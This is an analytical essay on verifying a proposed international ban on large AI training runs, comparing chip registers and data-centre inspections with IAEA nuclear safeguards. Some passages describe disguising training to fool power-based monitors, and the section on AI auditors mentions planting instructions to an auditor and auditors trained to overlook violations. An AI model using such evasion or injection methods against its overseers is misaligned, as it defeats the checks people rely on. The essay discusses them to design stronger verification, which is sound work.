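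Countries made similar complaints when they founded the IAEA. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the agency's board, describes how twelve states negotiated its membership in 1956. The first draft reserved most seats for suppliers of nuclear technology and material. Denmark warned of "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". India's delegate said domination by a few industrial countries could produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before. The negotiators settled on 23 seats spread over eight regions. India joined the agency but stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory.

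The AI ban would be fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one way. That treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China would have to obey the same training limits as everyone else. But the most capable models that would stay in use are American and Chinese, and a country that was behind when the ban took effect could not legally catch up by training its own.

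The two powers could not ignore these objections. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up within a couple of years. They expect most governments to join out of fear of ASI, with security guarantees, access to computing and, if necessary, sanctions as further incentives. A few governments have leverage of their own. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need.

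Countries left out at the start may also wait a long time for a seat. IAEA members amended the statute twice in the agency's first two decades to enlarge the board. In 1999 they approved another amendment, which would increase the board from 35 seats to 43, but Mayhew reports that it is still not in force. Two thirds of all members must accept it, and the IAEA notes that the number required keeps rising as more countries join. Under the MIRI draft, enlarging the council would require only two signatures, but each signatory would be giving another country a veto.

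Wide membership can be hard to combine with strong inspection rights. The INF treaty had two main parties and permanent monitors, while the much larger Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention does combine nearly universal membership with strong inspection rights, at least on paper. Its negotiators had an easier task than the drafters of an AI ban would, because by the 1990s most armies saw little use for chemical weapons.

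Taiwan is a particularly awkward case because its company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island as its territory and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

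That precedent would solve the membership problem but not the problem of control. The IAEA sends its own staff to Taiwan, whereas the MIRI draft relies heavily on American and Chinese inspectors. Taiwan would be unlikely to admit Chinese officials to its most valuable factories, and China might reject any arrangement that treated Taiwan as a separate party. The secretariat could send staff from other countries instead, but China would then have to trust them, and it would still receive everything they reported.

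### Designs with more voters

MIRI had earlier proposed a much broader organisation in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with an annual conference of all members. Its council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected states. A simple majority could approve a challenge inspection, so China would have only one of the fifteen votes on whether inspectors could visit its own base. The agency would also keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. MIRI acknowledges in the commentary that governments would have to trust an international organisation with more authority, and might doubt its independence from its strongest members.

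| | Council members with a vote | Ordinary decisions | Inspecting a suspected site | Amending the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 2 at first | consensus | consensus to start | consensus of the council |
| Earlier MIRI version | 15 | majority | majority to start | acceptance by every member |
| IAEA | 35 | majority of those voting | a board majority can demand access | acceptance by two thirds of members |
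| OPCW | 41 | two thirds of all council members | three quarters of the council to stop | a majority of members, with none voting against |

The earlier version also has a veto problem, because any one state, however small, could block a change to the main text. Every member would have to accept an amendment, unless the council recommended it, in which case it would pass if nobody objected within 90 days. Technical limits would be easier to change, since they would need only a council majority.

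*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that regulates large training runs rather than banning them. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would give people who understand the evidence more say in the decision to stop. But the institutes usually answer to their own governments, so an American institute might find it hard to halt a project the president wanted.

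Other proposals rely more on checks that leave less to political judgement. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy advanced AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that states tend not to request a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally, and propose that unusual computing activity should trigger one automatically. An unexplained jump in a site's electricity use might be enough, and inspectors could then visit without a government's accusation or a council's approval. Experts would still have to decide how large a jump should trigger an inspection, and a low threshold would send inspectors to many factories that were not breaking the ban. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could veto the experts' threshold.

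## The chip register

Articles V and VI of the MIRI draft would create a list of the buildings that should contain AI chips. A council would need this list before it could debate a suspicious building. Governments would find the chips they already have, gather them in declared sites and report every later move until inspectors watched the chips being destroyed. Factories would account for new chips from the day they made them. A hidden data centre needs chips, so if the count is accurate, missing chips may be the first sign of cheating.

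### Finding the chips that already exist

Each member would have 120 days to locate every set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, move it to a declared site and give the secretariat a register. Each entry would list the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services already know most of the largest data centres and could probably find those with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure whether the services could find sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. To find small sites, governments would need compulsory reporting, distributors' sales records, data on electricity use, and interviews with the technicians who build data centres.

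Most AI chips belong to a few companies and are in a few countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the capacity added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. These two countries, the council's first two members, could therefore find over four fifths of that capacity on their own territory. The rest, more than 3 million H100-equivalents, is in countries that would have no vote on the treaty.

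Owners would keep their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it is as long as it accepted monitoring. A university with forty H100s might have to send them to a larger site and use them over the internet, as customers of cloud companies already do. The secretariat could tell a country to merge sites if there were too many to watch. Some governments might object that merging sites puts their computing in a few places that a rival could easily attack. Scher and colleagues count this vulnerability as an advantage, because it would make a violator's chips easier to disable.

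A weakness of the timetable is that the register and the chip moves have the same deadline, so chips could be moved for four months before other governments had a full list to check them against. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of missiles and sites when they signed, and inspectors then checked the lists. Scher and colleagues discuss a staged version, in which data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under control in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, but they worry that stages would give states more chances to hide chips. Drafters could instead demand a provisional list in the first few weeks and leave the final deadline for moving chips unchanged.

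Smaller sets of chips would stay off the register, and the draft doesn't limit how many a country may have. A thousand owners with 15 H100s each could legally hold 15,000 unregistered chips. The owners would not be allowed to connect them or use them for a forbidden run, and governments would have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. Scher and colleagues considered registering these chips too, but they expect few to remain once governments have listed the clusters. The IAEA, by contrast, lets a country exempt no more than one kilogram of plutonium and similar material from safeguards in total, far less than a bomb needs. A similar national limit on unregistered chips would close the gap, though governments could hardly enforce it without registering sales.

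### From the factory to destruction

New chips are easier to count than old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and most AI chips are made with a process that probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Article VI would have inspectors follow each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging, sale and installation at a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

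The count is somewhat uncertain even at the factory. A plant prints dozens of processors on each silicon disc and scraps the faulty ones, so inspectors need to know whether the scrap is real. The MIRI draft therefore treats broken and surplus chips as working chips until the secretariat certifies that someone has destroyed them, and it bans the sale of salvaged parts without permission. As a second check, inspectors could compare the stacks of high-bandwidth memory delivered to a packaging plant with the number of chips the plant declares, since each H100 has five working stacks.

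Once a chip is in a declared site, the country would have to keep its register accurate and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would give 14 days' notice and wait for the secretariat's approval, and inspectors could watch the move. IAEA rules also normally require about two weeks' notice before a country ships a significant amount of nuclear material abroad. Under the draft, the secretariat would usually approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else.

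The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines. Both the United States and China would have to approve each transfer, even between members, because a government could build a chip industry as a member and then leave. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could stockpile them for a quick breakout.

The register would generate millions of records a year. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, or nearly 9,000 a day from one supplier. Data centres held about 20 million AI chips, according to a July 2026 New York Times report quoted in *Weekly*, a newsletter about the chip industry. Epoch AI thinks such chips typically last three to six years. If the stock stayed at 20 million and chips lasted five years, inspectors would have to certify the destruction of 4 million a year,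 or about 11,000 a day. If 1% of the certificates were false, 40,000 chips a year could go missing.

The few companies that supply AI chips are spread across more than one country. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. The United States could learn a lot about Nvidia's output from American company records, but to count Huawei's it would need inspectors in Chinese factories.

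### How the IAEA counts nuclear material

The closest precedent for the register is the IAEA's material accounting. The operator of a nuclear plant records everything that enters and leaves, and periodically measures what is there. Inspectors check the records and take measurements of their own. The key figure is called material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

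The agency plans its checks around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear bomb. It also sets timeliness goals for how soon inspectors should detect that such an amount is missing. The goals are shorter for material that someone could quickly turn into a bomb. Inspectors can relax some of them in countries that have accepted broader inspections.

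| Material | Significant quantity | Standard timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Material unaccounted for is almost never exactly zero, even when nobody has taken any, because nobody can perfectly measure plutonium that is dissolved in acid or stuck inside pipes. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel. With a measurement uncertainty of 1%, a typical standard for such plants, the annual balance could easily be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors relying on that balance alone could detect a theft 95% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, only if the loss were at least about 3.3 times the uncertainty, or 264 kg. The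 IAEA therefore also uses cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

Such a gap appeared in Japan, which reported in 2003 that its older plant at Tokai had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977. Officials later cut the unexplained amount to 59 kg after revising their estimates of the plutonium in the fuel and the waste. Nobody showed that any plutonium had left the plant, but accounting alone could not rule it out.

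Chips should be much easier to account for than plutonium in a pipe, because inspectors can count them as separate items, as they do with fuel assemblies at a power station. If a register lists 50,000 serial numbers and inspectors find 49,990, ten chips are missing, and the operator can't attribute the difference to measurement error. Inspectors would still have to check that the serial numbers were genuine and that the chips were not dummies.

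The harder problem is registering the chips that already exist when the treaty begins. South Africa had already built and dismantled six nuclear bombs when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors then spent about two years on the old records of its enrichment plants before they were satisfied that it had declared all its highly enriched uranium, even though the country cooperated and had only a handful of plants. An AI treaty would begin with millions of chips that companies had bought, resold and rented to one another for years. It would also have to cover American and Chinese military chips, whereas the IAEA does not inspect either country's nuclear weapons material.

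Missing chips are a more temporary problem than missing plutonium because chips wear out. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a gap in old records remains a worry indefinitely. A chip that went missing in the first year of an AI treaty would probably be broken or badly outdated ten years later. If inspectors effectively controlled the factories, the missing stock would become less dangerous with age, unless better methods allowed violators to do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues still want to trace existing chips, because a violator needs only a certain number of hidden chips, however small a share of the world's stock that is.

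### What 100,000 missing chips could do

Suppose the register is 100,000 H100-equivalents short, and that one violator has collected them all in a hidden data centre. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the precision on which the MIRI draft bases its counts. Large training runs rarely keep chips fully busy, so assume 40% utilisation. The site then does

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second.

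It would pass the draft's main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and reach 10²⁶ in 29 days. In five months it could match the compute used to train Grok 4. Faster 8-bit arithmetic could cut these times by up to half.

Epoch AI estimates that the world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, so the 100,000 missing chips would be about 0.5% of the total. The share is probably smaller now, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If the total has grown at the same rate, it is approaching 40 million, and 100,000 would be about 0.25%. A register could therefore be 99.5% complete and still omit enough chips for a very large training run.

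| Missing H100-equivalents | Share of world stock, March 2026 | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00008% | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 7 hours | 29 days |

All four rows assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. Scher and colleagues get two years rather than five for sixteen chips because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

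The same arithmetic gives a rough significant quantity for chips of about 325 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the 90 days between updates of the register. At 2025 prices they would cost around $10 million. The world's stock in March 2026 contained about 62,000 such quantities. Tracking that many would be a big job, but the IAEA already safeguards 200,000 or more significant quantities of nuclear material.

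The comparison is loose, however. The eight-kilogram figure for plutonium is based on a weapon that physicists understand, but nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI would take. The draft's limit includes a safety margin, so 325 missing chips would break the rules but probably not cause a catastrophe. If the danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP, the significant quantity would be about 32,500 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could then tolerate much larger gaps in the register, but only if they were confident about that threshold.

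Timely detection is also much harder for chips than for plutonium. The IAEA can aim to notice missing plutonium within a month because making a bomb from it takes time. A violator with 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in seven hours, before inspectors could arrive. The register's main use against a large violation is therefore to make it hard to collect the chips, which takes much longer than the run itself.

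Public estimates of the world's chip stock are too rough to reveal a gap of this size in the register. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on company accounts, analysts' estimates and media reports, because chipmakers do not consistently publish how many chips they sell. Most of its 90% ranges span a factor of about two. It also leaves out smaller makers and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. A treaty body would need to compare the factories' shipping records for each chip with what buyers declare.

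### Smuggling, export controls and location checks

No international register of AI chips exists. The closest thing in force is the set of American export controls meant to keep the best chips from China and some other countries. The United States introduced broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026 the United States created a way for Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200, capped at half the number sold in the United States.

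Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had got 660,000 H100-equivalents past export controls and into China by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate was about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. If one organisation had put all those chips in a single data centre, it could have done 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour. But the chips went to many buyers, most of whom had no reason to hide from a treaty.

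Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legal supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false claims and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each seems to sell. The central figure was 530,000 from the first method and 700,000 from the second. The weakest part of the first method is the share of smuggling detected, which Epoch AI guesses is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion. But if the allegations are true and the chips arrived, the alleged chips alone would leave a gap of more than 1% in any register of the world's chips.

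The Megaspeed case shows what a register could add. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China. Under the MIRI draft, Singapore would have had to account for every chip within 90 days. Instead, the discrepancy emerged through the work of Nvidia and Bloomberg, neither of which could order Megaspeed to allow an inspection.

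Governments and chipmakers are also interested in checking a chip's location remotely. A trusted server can send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, and several servers can narrow the area. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data centre operators monitor their chips, including where they are. Location checks could help establish which country a chip is in, but usually not which building, and a chip its owner has disconnected will not reply.

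The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require such checks on the most advanced chips that American companies export. As introduced, it gave companies six months after it became law to add the checks, and required exporters to tell the government if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere it should not be. It would not cover chips already abroad without the feature, chips in American data centres, or Huawei's chips. A treaty would need rules for all of these. China might also reject checks that an American company controlled. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any.

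Better technology might eventually remove the need to gather chips in declared sites. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips with built-in controls strong enough to resist a government that feared getting caught. They think engineers could add similar controls to existing chips in another year or two, if someone already knew where the chips were. Until then, inspectors would need physical access to the chips, and owners could defeat purely remote checks by refusing to update the chips' software.

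A treaty would have one large advantage over export controls. American law forbids smuggling the chips into China, but Chinese law does not forbid selling them once they arrive, so Chinese authorities have little reason to help. If both countries joined a ban, both would have to look for missing chips, which should make private smuggling harder. This would help much less against a government that wanted to keep some chips for itself, because the officials in charge of its register would be hiding them.

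## Inspectors in declared data centres

Inspectors could use a complete register to find the chips, but not to learn what they are computing. Chips that serve customers by day can train a forbidden model at night. Most treaties rely on routine inspections, which are scheduled or random visits to declared sites. Article VII of the MIRI draft goes further, requiring members to accept continuous checks on how every covered cluster is used, which the draft calls chip-use verification. Inspectors would have to confirm that the registered chips are present, determine whether they are training or running models, and make sure that approved training uses only permitted methods. They would have to do this without taking the owner's secrets.

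### Counting the chips

MIRI thinks inspectors could begin almost immediately to count chips, look for tampering, audit security and install cameras. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 of the IAEA's tools and proposes that data centres submit itemised lists like those nuclear plants submit, covering memory and networking equipment as well as chips. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because no organisation has the power to demand such lists, but the treaty would create one.

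Between visits, the IAEA relies on more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals. Seals work well on containers of spent fuel that nobody needs to open for years, but less well in a large data centre, where technicians often replace failed parts. An inspector or a camera would have to witness each opening.

IAEA inspectors also compare a plant's plans with the building itself, a check that NTI calls design information verification. In a data centre, the wiring would matter most, because one undeclared cable could carry data past the monitoring equipment. World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint* recommends planning for inspection before construction to avoid costly alterations later, but an AI treaty would start with data centres that weren't designed for inspection.

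### Telling training from inference

Electricity use is one of the most promising clues to whether a data centre is training a model. During training, chips process a batch of data, exchange results and update the model's weights, then start again. In a large run, thousands of chips do this in step, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

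*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's main supply. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes. An operator who varied the amount of work in each step could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method detected at least 87% of such runs. In small training tests, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to get the same result. The detection rates come from simulated power data, and other work with a similar pattern of power use could cause false alarms. A full day of observation is also too long at the largest sites, which could pass the draft's main limit within hours.

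Sensors on individual chips can help inspectors detect training within seconds. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded it running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The most effective disguise mixed brief updates to a small part of the model into long stretches of inference. Without earlier examples of this disguise, the software detected it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a test for the dip in power when weights change raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

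*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector trained only on declared work, which flags everything else because inspectors cannot anticipate every disguise. On one chip, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But it relies on a baseline recording that contains only declared work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of baseline, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely, perhaps by loading the declared software themselves.

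At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would also produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips trigger at once, because a forbidden run needs a lot of chips or a lot of time.

The draft allows training runs below 10²² FLOP without permission, so detecting training does not prove a violation. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would reach that limit in about seven hours. Inspectors would therefore have to record how many chips were training and for how long.

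The draft also lets the secretariat make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could do this now by limiting the speed of connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so slowly connected chips can run models for customers but cannot efficiently train a large one. The limit would stop working if researchers learned to train well over slow connections, which is one reason the draft bans research on spreading training across many sites.

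### Checking an approved run

Once inspectors had checked a training run's code against the list of permitted methods and approved it, the developer could make only small changes agreed in advance. The secretariat could ask for saved copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

Inspectors would still need to know that the developer ran the approved code. They could repeat part of the run on trusted chips and compare the result with the saved copies, then use power readings to check that the declared work accounts for all the site's computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider this promising but list as unsolved the problem that a developer might write code or choose data specifically to pass a partial repeat.

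*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a check that would also cover inference. Devices at the edge of the site would compute a hash of all traffic in and out and record the time. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change. If inspectors later had doubts, the operator would have to show that the declared work matched the recorded hashes.

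Deciding what counts as a new method may be harder than any of this. The draft's definition of methods includes the selection and generation of training data, where corrections can noticeably improve a model, as they did in *No Second Run*. An inspector would have to decide whether a better text filter was routine maintenance or a forbidden advance. These decisions could be frequent, because sixty-four H100s can finish a run of 10²² FLOP in under two days. One busy university site could therefore request about 200 approvals a year from each government. The secretariat could reduce the load by making approval the default for safe kinds of work.

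### Protecting secrets from the inspectors

Many of the inspectors would work for a rival government. The draft forbids them to take data or storage devices off the site, and it requires supervision and logs whenever the secretariat's staff read training data, but no rule can stop inspectors from remembering a clever method.

Sensors can leak secrets too. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used power and magnetic signals to recover the design and weights of AI models, and sometimes users' text. A less detailed sensor might be a good compromise, since their own results were almost as accurate when they kept only one in 256 measurements.

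*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests a neutral data centre that rival governments would build and guard together. A developer would send it encrypted code and data, and the centre would test them against the rules and release only the verdict. Each government would have to trust the centre's hardware, but nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think simpler monitoring devices, made with older technology, would be easier for both sides to check.

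The draft also allows sensitive sites, such as military data centres, to have fewer foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring. Governments would probably insist on this. But the ban would then rely most on unproven technology in the places where a government could most easily hide a forbidden run.

### What works today

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The table breaks this down by type of check.

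| Check | State of the technology | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, installing cameras | usable now | almost immediate (MIRI) |
| Devices outside the chip, such as power sensors and network monitors | early tests and simulations | perhaps several months to design, build and deploy (Harack and colleagues) |
| New controls inside chips | not ready | two to five years to develop (Scher and colleagues), and several years before such chips are common (Harack and colleagues) |
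| Full check of declared computing that protects secrets | not ready | a few years of intense work (Harack and colleagues) |

Building a device takes less time than making it hard to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around technical checks, on or off the chip, until researchers make substantial progress. They also studied only operations that use thousands of chips for months, whereas the MIRI draft covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use but says it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring by itself.

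Under the draft, if the secretariat cannot get enough assurance about a set of chips, their owner must switch them off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. If Harack and colleagues are right about the present state of verification, that rule could close many data centres for years, although the treaty is supposed to leave existing AI in use. Scher and colleagues expect permanent on-site monitoring to provide the missing assurance until better technology arrives. The United States or China could also veto an order to switch off its own chips, which would keep services running but leave the other government without the assurance it wanted.

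### Monitoring inference

Inference is harder to monitor than training because inspectors have no simple limit to check. Summarising hospital records and designing a better training algorithm involve much the same kind of computing, so inspectors cannot tell them apart with a power meter. Inspectors, or software acting for them, would have to examine what users ask and what the model answers. Some of that text will contain medical records, trade secrets or military plans. AI companies already screen conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how thorough this screening is. Forbidden AI research may be harder to recognise than weapons work, since almost any programmer could ask a model to make code run faster.

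Some inference is part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever worked. The draft counts this process as training. But a violator could generate the attempts in a declared data centre, where they would look like ordinary use, and adjust the weights on a few chips elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues wrote few rules for inference because, in August 2025, existing AI did not "obviously seem capable enough" to help much in creating superintelligence. Models have since become that capable. In *No Second Run*, a small laboratory used AI agents, which run on inference, to help build a model, and companies with stronger models and more chips have probably gone further.

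Inspectors would also have to check whether legal models were being used for forbidden research. Suppose an operator ran thousands of copies of a legal model and they found a way to cut the computation needed for training by a factor of seven. The operator would have broken the draft's ban on such research without exceeding any training limit, and the inspectors on site might be the only outsiders able to notice. They could require operators to keep sealed logs of inference, then read a random sample of sessions. If 1% of sessions involved forbidden research, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the share were 0.01%, inspectors would need to read about 30,000 for the same chance. Even then, the logs would have to be complete and the inspectors would have to recognise forbidden research when they read it.

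Inspectors cannot monitor every copy of a model whose weights are already public. The draft lets anyone own sixteen H100s without registering them, and together these have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which would take up about half of that memory at one byte per weight. So a small group could legally run a powerful published model without inspectors knowing. But it could not run thousands of copies at once, so monitoring declared data centres would still limit the scale of covert research.

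### How many inspectors?

A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after holidays, illness and training. The draft does not say how many sites there would be. If there were 1,000, each with one American and one Chinese inspector always present, the treaty would need

1,000 sites × 2 posts × 5 people = 10,000 inspectors.

No existing arms control inspectorate is close to that size.

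| Inspectorate | Inspectors | Work |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | a few hundred | more than 3,000 inspections and other field checks in 2024, at over 1,300 sites |
| OPCW | about 100 | about 240 visits to chemical industry sites a year before the pandemic |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, resident inspectors only | about 110 | two based at each commercial nuclear power plant |
| AI example | 10,000 | constant presence at 1,000 sites |

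The IAEA's visits are usually short. Its inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so about 38 were at sites worldwide on an average day. Continuous cover in the AI example would require 730,000 inspector-days a year, more than 50 times as many.

The resident inspectors at American nuclear plants are a closer match, because they have offices on site and get to know the plants well. But they mostly work normal hours. A nuclear operator can do little overnight that they would not discover later, whereas the operator of a large data centre could finish a forbidden training run before inspectors returned in the morning.

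Inspecting small sites less often would greatly reduce the number of inspectors needed. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs about a month to reach the main training limit, so monthly visits might be enough there, with cameras and power meters in between. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 sites are larger than that and have inspectors around the clock, which takes 2,000 people. The other 800 would need 9,600 visits a year, about three times the IAEA's total. If each visit took two inspectors two days, and each inspector spent 100 days a year in the field, that would add about 400 people, for a total of roughly 2,400. The split between large and small sites is a guess, but governments could make it more favourable by moving chips into fewer buildings.

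Recruiting even that many would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. There are already doubts about whether the European Union's AI Office has enough expertise. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal to enlarge the office's safety unit to 100 people. A ban would probably put some AI engineers out of work and make them easier to hire. Many inspectors would not need such skills, since a technician can count chips and check seals.

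### Could AI do the inspecting?

AI could do much of the inspectors' reading and watching. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA uses machine learning to search satellite images and publications for signs that a country's declarations are incomplete. The agency's database of public information collects new items twice a day and ranks them by likely relevance. Krawec reports that analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding them. A language model could do similar work in a data centre by comparing training code with the permitted list, watching camera footage and searching inference logs. It could search every session instead of a sample, and no foreign official would have to read the sessions that broke no rules.

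But software cannot pull out a server to see whether the chips inside are real. It might replace the night shifts at the 200 large sites in the example, which would reduce the staff there from 2,000 to about 500 and the total to about 900. Someone would still have to respond to alarms. The draft suggests that inspection teams should be able to reach any site from an international airport within 12 hours, by which time 100,000 chips could have passed the main training limit. The largest sites would therefore need either inspectors on site at night or a remote switch to turn the chips off. The draft mentions such a switch but gives control of it to the council, where the United States and China would both have to agree to use it.

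Trust would be a bigger obstacle to using AI auditors than ability. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept an all-clear from an American model, which its makers could have trained to overlook certain violations. An operator could also plant instructions to the auditor in code or data, or practise against a copy of the auditor until they found a way to hide violations. The IAEA's *AI for Nuclear Verification*, a workshop report, recommends keeping human oversight and controls, even though nuclear material cannot contain instructions that mislead the agency's software.

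The most plausible arrangement is for each government to run its own AI auditor on the same data inside a neutral data centre. Neither government would have to trust the other's model, and the centre could release only a short verdict, which would limit the secrets the auditors could pass on. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep some of their tests secret, which would make it harder for operators to practise for them. If the American auditor reported a violation and the Chinese one did not, people from both countries would have to examine the evidence, so the inspectorate would still need experts who understood AI training well enough to settle the dispute.

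## Searching for undeclared sites

Inspectors could monitor every declared data centre perfectly and still miss a violation, because a government that plans to break the ban is unlikely to declare the building it will use. Iraq, North Korea and Syria all let in international inspectors while hiding forbidden work or weapons from them.

### Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared and could go only where Iraq kept it. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235 until it can fuel a bomb. In November 1990 inspectors found all the declared fuel in place, but Iraq already had a crash plan to make a bomb from that fuel between inspections.

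Iraq lost the Gulf War early the next year, and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. In June 1991 guards kept a team out of a military base near Fallujah. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw lorries leaving by another gate. Their colleagues chased and photographed the convoy while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The lorries were carrying parts of calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with large magnets. The United States had used calutrons in the 1940s and then dropped them as inefficient, so few Western analysts expected to find them in Iraq. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July. In September another team found papers on bomb design in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days because they refused to return the papers.

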